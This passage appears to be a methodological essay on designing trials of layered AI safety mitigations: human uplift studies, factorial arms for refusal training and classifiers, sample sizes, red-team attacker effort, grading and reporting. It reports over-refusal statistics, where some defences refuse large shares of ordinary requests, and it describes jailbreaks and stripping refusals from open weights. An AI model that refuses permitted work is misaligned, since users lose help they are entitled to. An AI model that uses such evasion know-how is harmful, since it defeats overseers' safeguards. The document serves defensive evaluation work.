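In the pilot, but not in the larger trial, an expert also offered help to participants who were stuck, which could include advice on writing prompts. This help would have narrowed the gap between the groups if the internet group got stuck more often. But the prompting advice could have widened it by making the AI more useful than it would be to a novice working alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the help makes it uncertain how well the control group would have done unaided.

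They recommend choosing a task that very few people can complete without AI, which leaves room for improvement. The core sequence in the larger trial met that condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. Some AI users must also be able to complete the task, and researchers may need a sizeable pilot to find a suitable one. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how AI helps instead of testing hypotheses. A small study can do that well, for example by showing where people get stuck, but it can't give a developer a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

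Developers' own trials can be harder to assess. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of results published without important details of method because of safety concerns. One researcher interviewed for the paper complained that model cards often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

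### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The studies covered several fields, most often biology. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Hong co-authored both this paper and the 153-person trial, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

A developer can change the AI while a study is running. An interviewee who had described a cybersecurity study reported "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update, and his team could no longer get the earlier version. Suppose a model gives 20 points of uplift before such an update and 4 afterwards, and participants spend half their time with each version. If the effects average out, the measured uplift will be 12 points, which is not correct for either version.

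Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases in which an AI system is updated during a trial. If everyone in the AI arm gets the update at once, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, people in the same arm receive different treatments. The 153-person trial roughly fits the first case, since its AI arm gained access to new models as companies released them. Interviewees proposed that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

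Developers often change several things in one update, so comparing trial participants from before and after an update may not isolate the effect of refusals. The control group would show how much results changed over the same period for reasons unrelated to the update, but a drop in uplift could still come from a weaker tool or a new system prompt. A phased release would give better evidence if the developer turned on only one mitigation and randomized the order in which accounts received it.

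People in the control group may also use AI. Interviewees pointed out that a patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas someone in an internet-only group can easily open a chatbot. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional AI use. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, the measured effect would have been about 5% too small, so a true gain of 10 points would have appeared as 9.5. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The main uncertainty is whether others used AI without admitting it.

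To prevent such contamination, researchers can supply restricted laptops, block websites and keep the groups apart. Interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Rewards for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker presumably would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Blinding participants is rarely possible, because people can tell whether they are using a chatbot. Participants who expect the chatbot to help may try harder, and those without one may become discouraged. Hong and colleagues found that, over the trial, AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while internet users increasingly believed it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that expectations didn't distort the result much.

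### Should everyone get the same interface and training?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the control group use a placeholder interface with the same layout but with the AI features disabled, so that the trial does not bundle the AI with a better interface or extra training.

One objection to giving the control group everything except the AI is that real users get the AI, interface and training together. Nobody uses a language model without some kind of interface, and no one would choose a chat window with no AI behind it. A company that sells an AI laboratory assistant with a document library and a training course wants to know what the whole product does, as does a government worried about its misuse. A pragmatic trial of the bundle would answer that question better than a trial that gave the control group the library and course.

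Both positions are reasonable because they concern different effects. If researchers want to measure the effect of the AI itself, they should give the control group anything it could use without AI, such as the document library. Otherwise they may mistake the benefit of a well-organised library for that of a language model. If they want to measure the effect of releasing the product, they should include the library as part of the treatment.

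Training in how to use AI is harder to handle because it offers little to people who have no AI. Giving it to both groups, as Hong and colleagues did, keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the training contributes. Measuring that would require another arm with AI and no training. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first but to do much better after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they might do a few years after a model's release. Extensive training may be realistic in a trial meant to estimate that later performance, even though it means testing AI and training as a bundle.

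### Why AI against the internet doesn't test mitigations

To measure a mitigation's effect, researchers have to compare AI with the mitigation to AI without it. An internet-only group can't provide this comparison because it doesn't use AI. If people with a protected model do no better than people with only the internet, the model may be unable to help them, or it may be able to help but refuse.

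Suppose 6% of people complete a task with the internet, and 6% complete it with a model that has refusal training. If 6% would also complete it with the same model without refusal training, the training made no difference to this outcome. If 30% would, the training removed 24 percentage points of uplift. A trial with only the first two groups would produce the same results in both cases.

A developer who mistakes the second case for the first might conclude that the model is harmless and relax its protection, or publish its parameters for anyone to alter. An attacker who then removed the refusal training would get the full 24 points. A trial therefore needs an arm with all the mitigations removed to measure how much the model could help an attacker.

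A positive result is easier to interpret. If people with the protected model do better than people with the internet, the mitigations have not removed all of the uplift. But the result doesn't show how much uplift they removed, or which mitigations removed it.

Separating the effects of refusal training and classifiers takes five arms. The completion rates here are invented.

| Arm | Refusal training | Classifiers | Invented completion rate |
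|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet only** | – | – | 10% |
| **AI without mitigations** | No | No | 30% |
| **Refusals only** | Yes | No | 16% |
| **Classifiers only** | No | Yes | 14% |
| **Both** | Yes | Yes | 11% |

The unprotected model gives 20 points of uplift (30 − 10). Refusal training alone removes 14 of them, classifiers alone remove 16, and the two together remove 19, leaving 1 (11 − 10). Adding classifiers to a model that already has refusal training removes 5 points (16 − 11).

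The four AI arms form a complete factorial design, and the internet arm is the baseline for measuring uplift. The trial by Hong and colleagues seems to have had only the first and third of these five arms. Its result would therefore be compatible with a large hidden capability, though how large depends on how often the models refused. The tasks were harmless, so refusals may have been rare.

### What five arms would cost

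Five arms the size of those in the 153-person trial would need about 380 people, but some of the effects are too small to detect reliably with that many. The following estimates use the invented completion rates and Hong and colleagues' planning standards, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| **AI without mitigations against internet only** | 30% against 10% | About 70 |
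| **Both mitigations against refusals only** | 11% against 16% | About 800 |
| **Both mitigations against internet only** | 11% against 10% | About 16,000 |

A trial big enough to show that the protected system gives one point of uplift is impossible in a laboratory. A developer might settle for showing that the uplift is below 5 points, which would take about 620 people per arm if the true rate were 10% in both arms. Even that trial would be far larger than usual. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed studies with a median of 110 participants, and only three of those studies had more than a thousand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing an interaction takes roughly four times the sample needed for a main effect.

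Running the trial in stages would save money. Researchers could begin with the internet-only arm and the AI arm without mitigations. If they measured uplift precisely and found none from the unprotected model, the mitigations would have none to remove on that outcome, and the other arms would be unnecessary for that model and population. If they found a large uplift, they could decide which mitigations were worth testing with people. The later arms would need new internet-only and unprotected groups for comparison, since participants and the internet might have changed.

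### Harmless tasks and dangerous models

Ethics limits these trials as much as cost does. Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and recommend tasks in which no likely mistake could create a hazard.

Using a harmless task works for measuring what a model can do, but it makes mitigations hard to test. If refusal training and classifiers work as intended, they will let participants get help with the task, and all four AI arms will give about the same result. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the mitigations do nothing. Any difference between these arms would come from over-refusal.

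One solution would be to train versions of the mitigations that treat the harmless substitute task as forbidden. With Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, engineers could add the task to the constitution's forbidden subjects. The trial would then test whether this kind of mitigation can stop a determined novice. Its result would apply to the real mitigations only if the substitute were about as easy to detect as the dangerous task it replaces, which researchers would have to check separately.

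Participants in the arms without mitigations could use the model for something outside the study, so researchers would need to supervise its use and keep it on their own machines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests offering the control group access to the AI afterwards, for fairness. That is sensible for a tutoring system, but here researchers should offer only the version with mitigations.

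Publishing the results could also help an attacker, for example by revealing which mitigation is weak. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks and authorise publication. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which trusted reviewers see more of the method than the public does.

### Questions a model can answer without human participants

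Many questions about mitigations don't require human participants. Without them, testers can measure attack success rate in all four cells at much lower cost, and they can use questions that would be unsafe to act on in a laboratory. They can also compare the released model with an otherwise identical one without refusal training on the same questions, which can reveal knowledge that refusals hide.

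If people in an unprotected arm complete a task with a model's help, researchers could replay their recorded prompts to the protected versions and count how many of the useful answers disappear. If nearly all of them do, another arm may not be worth the expense. However, a person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, search the web or give up, and a replay would not capture these reactions. It could therefore overestimate the protection against persistent people.

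AI agents can also help plan a trial. One interviewee suggested using them as additional participants in pilot studies, to find unclear instructions or unintended shortcuts before recruiting people. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently from people and should complement human participants, not replace them.

Tests of a model by itself can't show whether a novice will ask the right question, recognise a bad answer or have steady hands. Human trials are worth running mainly to answer these questions and to check whether changes in a model's answers change what people can do. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful answers could reduce uplift by much less than 95%, because one useful answer may be enough, or by more, if the task has many steps and a person needs help with each.

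## How to construct a trial of layered mitigations

Each study in the table left some component's effect unmeasured. In most of them, a few more arms would have measured it.

| Study | What differed between the arms | What the study could separate | What would separate the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis care (ProCESS)** | Catheter, oxygen target, transfusion rule, dobutamine and the way of guiding fluids | The whole set from a simpler protocol | Arms that each omit one element of EGDT |
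| **Household sanitation in Bangladesh** | Water, sanitation, handwashing, nutrition and promoters' visits | Each component alone, and nutrition from a package of the other three | Arms with pairs of components, and a control group that promoters also visit |
| **Claude's browser extension (November 2025)** | The model, and a set of safeguards | The new model from the new safeguards | Old and new versions of the classifier, warning and system prompt in every combination |
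| **Constitutional Classifiers (2025 automated test)** | Classifiers | What they add to a model that already refuses | The same classifiers on a helpful-only model |
| **Safe-completion** | Training method in the matched runs; much else too in the released models | The method's effect in a smaller model | GPT-5's pre-trained model with refusal training, and several runs of each method |
| **Data filtering and circuit breaking** | Either mitigation, both or neither | Each effect and the interaction | Filtering in only one phase of training |
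| **Novices in a biology laboratory** | Access to AI | AI from the internet alone | AI arms with and without each mitigation |

The effort needed to add an arm varies greatly. Anthropic could pair an old warning with a new classifier by changing a configuration, but OpenAI would have to repeat the later stages of GPT-5's training, and a biology laboratory would have to recruit hundreds more novices. Testing refusals and a classifier takes relatively little effort, at least for a developer that already has a version of its model without refusal training.

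### From the decision to the arms

Suppose a company runs a refusal-trained model behind a classifier and is deciding whether the classifier's benefit justifies the computing power it uses and the over-refusal it causes. That decision determines the estimand, which is the difference in the rate of harmful answers between the current model with the classifier and the same model without it, on the kinds of attack the company expects. The trial needs only two arms, but the company also has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets and what counts as a harmful answer, since either choice can change the result a great deal.

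To learn how much the classifier would matter after a jailbreak that defeats refusals, the company needs two more arms, which complete the four-cell table. Both use a helpful-only model, meaning one without refusal training. Testers should first check that this model does about as well as the released model on harmless tasks. Otherwise the two rows of the table would differ in ability as well as in refusals.

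With more components, the number of possible arms grows quickly and the company has to choose among designs.

| Design | Arms for 3 components | Arms for 5 components | What it shows about each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full factorial** | 8 | 32 | Its effect against every background, and all interactions |
| **Add-on to the bare model** | 4 | 6 | Its effect when no other component is present |
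| **Leave-one-out** | 4 | 6 | Its effect when all the others are present |
| **Half of the full factorial** | 4 | 16 | Its average effect, mixed with some interactions |

A full factorial is feasible when each test is one short automated answer. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) studied how instructions affect the code that models write. It tested 27 conditions on 164 problems with five models, which took 22,140 runs. Human attackers could hardly cover that many conditions.

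Leave-one-out suits a developer who wants to drop one layer from a working system, but it can make overlapping layers look useless. In the invented four-cell table, removing the classifier raises the rate of harmful answers by 6 points and removing refusal training raises it by 1, but removing both raises it by 96. The developer can detect this overlap by adding an arm with no mitigations. If harmful answers increase only slightly when each layer is removed alone but increase a lot when all are removed, the layers overlap, and the developer should test some pairs before dropping anything.

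### What a fractional design cannot tell apart

A fractional factorial trial tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each component is present in half of the arms. For components A, B and C, one such design tests A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. In the following invented example, two different explanations predict the same results in those four arms.

| Arm | Tested? | Harmful answers if each component removes 20 points | Harmful answers if A does nothing and B and C work only together |
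|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No | 70% | 50% |
| **A** | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| **B** | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| **C** | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| **A and B** | No | 30% | 50% |
| **A and C** | No | 30% | 50% |
| **B and C** | No | 30% | 10% |
| **A, B and C** | Yes | 10% | 10% |

To estimate A's effect, an analyst takes the average rate in the arms with A and subtracts the average in the arms without it:

½[p(A) + p(ABC)] − ½[p(B) + p(C)] = 30% − 50% = −20 points

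To estimate the interaction between B and C, the analyst compares the arms that have both or neither with the arms that have just one. In this design, that means comparing A and ABC with B and C, which is also how the analyst estimates A's effect. The analyst therefore can't distinguish A's effect from the interaction between B and C. The same is true of B's effect and the interaction between A and C, and of C's effect and the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call such pairs of effects aliases.

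An analyst who assumed no interactions would credit A with 20 points even if it did nothing. That assumption is a poor one for layered mitigations, though it is often reasonable in industrial experiments, where fractional designs are common. Refusals and classifiers stop many of the same requests, and some safeguards work only in combination with others. In Claude's browser extension, for example, the warning does nothing unless a classifier has flagged something. With five components, half of the full factorial is safer, because its 16 arms can separate each component's effect from all interactions between two or three components.

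### Keeping the rest of the system the same

Once the company has chosen its arms, it should freeze the model, the classifier and its threshold, the system prompt and the grader until testing ends. If engineers must fix one of these parts midway, they should apply the fix to every arm that uses it and restart the trial. Running the arms at the same time, in random order, also protects against unnoticed changes.

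Some of those changes can come from the servers. A server saves computing power by processing several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this changes refusals by sending the same prompts to three small open models under different batch conditions. The models were set to always choose the most probable next token. Automated scoring found a changed outcome in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ability tests.

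The real effect was smaller. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. He puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, though he was the only reviewer. Across 15 models, changes were about as common in safety tests as in ability tests, and the rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39%. When he reran 55 of the suspect cases on one server, 22 changed with the standard software and none changed with software that keeps the arithmetic the same at every batch size.

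An effect of 0.16% wouldn't matter in a comparison of 10% with 4%, but it could in one like Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.6, where new safeguards moved the attack success rate by 0.05 percentage points. The size of the effect in such a test is hard to estimate, because the models in the batch study were much smaller than Claude and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The simplest precaution is to run every arm on the same servers with the settings used in deployment. Testers can also run one unchanged system as if it were two arms, so that any difference has to come from noise or a fault in the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind.

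The trial must also give the classifier the same input it would receive in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put a text classifier in front of two open models and measured what share of the system's refusals came from the classifier. The share was 41% to 45% when the classifier read the disguised prompts that attackers sent. When the researchers instead gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed classifier would have, its share rose to 99%, and the attack success rate, which had been between 25% and 48%, fell to about 1%. Its share was zero when the harmful text arrived through a channel it doesn't read.

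Counting the refusals from each layer takes little work, because a program can recognise the classifier's fixed message. But the researchers point out that the classifier's share of refusals does not measure its effect, since the model might have refused the same requests. In the invented four-cell table, a classifier that screens prompts first would block 950 requests, and the model would refuse another 10. The classifier would account for 99% of the refusals, but removing it would raise the rate of harmful answers by only 6 percentage points.

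### Prompts, attackers and graders

Every arm should get the same prompts, including some new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on new prompts.

Even new prompts can't show how well an arm would hold up against a person who adapts to it. Testing that requires attackers to work on each arm directly, with equal effort. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance per hour of breaking each of two equally weak systems. If attackers spend 20 hours on the first and 5 on the second, their chance of at least one success is 64% on the first and 23% on the second, so the second will probably look much safer.

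For effort to be equal, attackers on each arm need similar skill, the same tools and information, and the same payment for the same result. The company must also choose between giving each arm equal time and giving it an equal number of queries, because a slow classifier reduces how many attempts fit into an hour. Equal time seems closer to what a real attacker faces. Time to first success is a useful outcome to measure, since attackers will often break the weaker arm early and have hours left over.

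The company should assign attackers to arms at random. If there are too few attackers, each can attack both arms in random order, although what they learn from the first will help with the second. Testers can then replay every successful attack on every arm and record which arm it was written for, because the bundle will tend to look weak against attacks written for it and will look strong against those written for the bare model.

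Graders should see the answers in random order and without knowing which arm produced them. In one of Kadadekar's tests, the automated judge received only the prompt and the answer, not the batch condition. A classifier's standard refusal message would reveal the arm, so a program should count those messages and send graders only the other answers. An answer that the classifier cut off partway still needs grading, since the harmful part may already have appeared.

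### Measuring side effects

Testers also need to include harmless prompts, because without them a component that blocks everything will look excellent. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added eleven defences, one at a time, to six small open models. These add-on comparisons don't show how the defences combine, but they did show some striking side effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

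| Defence added to Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | Health questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.5% | 1.6% | 53% |
| **PPL, which blocks unusual-looking text** | 7.0% | 42.9% | 53% |
| **LlamaGuard, a separate classifier** | 6.0% | 2.8% | 15% |
| **Self-Defend, in which the model first examines the request** | 1.5% | 4.4% | 14% |
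| **Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the request** | 31.5% | 5.1% | 12% |

No single test of side effects would have caught all of these problems. PPL preserves accuracy on exam questions but refuses between 42% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six models. LlamaGuard refuses few ordinary requests but severely lowers the score on health questions. The researchers say rule-based defences such as PPL are often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant, because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. That advice is hard to reconcile with the refusal rates they report for PPL.

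Side effects also vary between models. Self-Defend refused 4.4% of ordinary requests on Llama but 67.7% on Mistral, so a company has to measure side effects on its own system. If it then compares classifiers at the same over-refusal rate, as Anthropic's researchers did, it won't mistake a stricter threshold for better detection.

### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference the company cares about. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists. They usually combine this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. If each arm gets its own independent prompts, the number needed per arm is

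n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates of harmful answers, and the first factor is about 7.85 before rounding. Adding the classifier to the refusing model in the invented table lowers the rate from 10% to 4%, so n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0384) / 0.06², or about 280. Adding refusal training behind the classifier lowers the rate from 5% to 4%, so n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01², or about 6,740.

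Sending the same prompts to both arms can reduce these numbers greatly, because the difference then depends only on the prompts whose outcomes change. Let u be the share of prompts that get a harmful answer only without the component, and v the share that get one only with it. The total number of prompts is then

N = 7.85 × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)²

This is equivalent to the formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If refusal training can only block harmful answers, v is zero and u is 0.01, so the formula gives about 780 prompts.

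An exact calculation gives almost the same answer. If the component had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of six changes all going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Six changes in one direction are therefore just enough for a significant result. When one prompt in a hundred changes, testers need about 790 prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes.

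| Comparison | Different prompts in each arm | Same prompts, component can only block | Same prompts, some changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% against 4%** | 280 per arm | About 130 in total | – |
| **5% against 4%** | 6,740 per arm | About 790 in total | About 2,350 in total if u = 2% and v = 1% |

Testers can ensure that adding an output classifier only changes outcomes from answered to blocked. To do this, they save the model's answers once and run the classifier over the saved text. Refusal training produces a new model that writes a new answer to every prompt, so it can also change outcomes from blocked to answered. For example, the new model may phrase a harmful answer in a way the classifier no longer recognises. Random variation between answers also causes changes in both directions, even if the training has no effect.

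A mitigation can make things worse. In the study of eleven defences, Self-Paraphrase quadrupled the share of harmful requests that Llama accepted, perhaps because rewording a request keeps its purpose but removes the signs that would have led the model to refuse. A company testing refusal training should therefore run a pilot to estimate u and v before settling on 790 prompts. If outcomes in the two arms were unrelated, it would need 6,740 prompts, each sent to both arms.

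Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. He also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying the result of an ordinary sample-size calculator by one minus the correlation between the arms. With several popular calculators, this gives only half the number needed. For example, when comparing 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 prompts, while the correct formula gives 1,028.

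### Interactions and repeated attempts

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four cells instead of two. If the cells are about equally variable, that doubles the number of prompts needed in each cell, and there are twice as many cells. With rates near 10% in every cell and separate prompts in each, detecting a 6-point difference between two arms takes about 390 prompts per arm, or 780 in all. Detecting a 6-point interaction takes about 785 per cell, or 3,140 in all.

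Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. Halving the size of an interaction quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it, so a 3-point interaction would take about 12,600 prompts. The 89-point overlap in the invented table is unusually large, and a few dozen prompts per cell would reveal it. Using the same prompts in all four cells also helps, because testers can then calculate the interaction for each prompt and average the results.

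Repeated attempts on one prompt are clustered, so they add less information than attempts on new prompts. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the design effect for ten attempts is 3.7, so they give as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent prompts. The unpaired comparison of 5% with 4% would then need about 2,500 prompts per arm with ten attempts each, or 25,000 attempts per arm. Even with unlimited attempts per prompt, it would need about 2,000 prompts per arm.

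Testers can analyse such data by averaging the attempts on each prompt and comparing the averages between arms, with the prompt as the unit of analysis. They can also draw whole prompts at random, with all their attempts, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with whole questions, because rewordings of one question aren't independent. It also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation methods give standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the outcome is whether any of 200 attempts succeeds, each prompt counts as one success or failure.

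The number of clusters limits what a trial can detect. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of side effects from defences for AI agents' memory, asked many questions about only five conversations. One of its tests treats each conversation as a unit, which allows only 32 patterns of gains and losses. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, however many questions the researchers ask. The paper sensibly describes its null results as no effect detectable at this resolution, not as proof that the defences have no side effects. Prompts from the same human attacker also form a cluster, so five attackers who send 10,000 prompts still provide only five independent measurements of how hard a system is to break.

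### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before testing starts, the company should write down its main comparison, its sample size and its rules for grading partial refusals and empty answers. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) did part of this for its paired test of models with and without a safety layer, calculating beforehand that it needed 197 risky conversations per model for 80% power.

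Fixing the analysis in advance matters because reasonable analysts often get different numbers from the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. A developer that wants to keep or drop its classifier would be tempted to choose among such analyses after seeing the results.

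Testing many components also raises the risk of false positives. Eight arms allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and if none of the arms really differed, about one or two comparisons would appear significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons, not only those the user reports. The correction reduces power somewhat. If three comparisons are planned, the simplest method divides the 5% by three and requires about a third more prompts to make up for this.

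### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A good internal test helps outsiders only if the developer publishes enough of it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that companies should test and report dangerous capabilities both with and without mitigations. Results without mitigations estimate what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak, after retraining the model to remove its refusals, or with a stolen copy. Results with mitigations estimate what someone can get from the deployed system.

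Neither result is enough for every decision. If a model is dangerous without mitigations but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, the company might offer it through a controlled service but shouldn't publish its parameters. If a model is harmless but refuses poorly, releasing it may be safe, but the company needs better mitigations before its next, more capable model. Someone who saw only which harmful requests each model answered might think the second model was more dangerous.

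Bowen and colleagues illustrate the argument with four models from 2024. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of dangerous chemistry requests and o1 with no more than 15%, although both did well on a test of related knowledge. This comparison is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the researchers had no access to models without mitigations and had to estimate ability from multiple-choice questions that the released models rarely refuse. They also had only 39 dangerous requests, and in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their shorter account, they call their risk thresholds arbitrary.

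Reporting results from before and after both mitigations are added would still leave a bundled comparison, because it covers only two of the four combinations of model version and classifier setting. A developer that already has both versions of its model could test the other two by running the old version with the classifier and the new version without it.

One reason for developers to object is that a single result can be enough to show that a release is safe. If the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter, and if the protected model reliably refuses, its hidden abilities may not matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help a company plan for stronger models and for the failure of its safeguards. This is a convincing reason to collect both results, but a less convincing reason to delay releasing a plainly harmless model.

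Security is a more serious worry, because a thief would want a helpful-only model, and a company that creates one just for reporting adds a risk. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict access controls, and confidential reports to government institutes where publication would be dangerous. Critics also point out that capability tests can miss what a more skilled attacker would extract. The researchers accept this and suggest treating the results as lower bounds and adding a safety margin. They concede that their proposal addresses misuse by people, not the risk that a model behaves deceptively.

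Companies must also say precisely what "before" means. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some tests as running without guardrails, although the models still refused requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to name the exact model version and the mitigations active during testing. It also asks for the number of runs, the uncertainty, any results under alternative conditions, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. Where details are too sensitive to publish, it suggests that an independent body review them and add a statement to the report.

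For layered mitigations, a report needs a few more items:

- the rate of harmful answers in every arm, with the number of prompts and attempts
- the over-refusal rate in every arm, on a named set of harmless prompts
- who wrote the attacks, against which arm, and with how much time, information and pay
- how the arms were served and graded, and whether the graders knew which arm they were grading
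- any combination of components that the company didn't test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for wording claims from human trials. The template includes the population, the comparison, the effect with its interval, and the limits of the finding. For the invented classifier, the claim might read: "On 1,000 new jailbreak prompts with one attempt each, adding the classifier to the refusal-trained model lowered harmful answers from 10% to 4%, a reduction of 6 points (95% interval 4.5 to 7.5). The effect on a model whose refusals have failed is unknown." The interval assumes that the classifier ran on saved answers and could only block them.

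### When to test only the deployed bundle

A company doesn't need the extra arms if its only question is whether the finished system is safe enough to release. It needs to measure how often determined attackers succeed against that system and compare the rate with a limit set beforehand. If the limit is 0.5% of attacks, about 600 independent prompts with no harmful answers would put the upper end of the 95% confidence range at that level. The money for separating the components would usually be better spent on stronger attacks.

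Testing only the bundle is enough for routine checks after a software update if the layers always run together and nobody plans to remove one. It is not enough when an attacker can disable a layer, as with an open-weight model, or when the company wants to drop one to save money.
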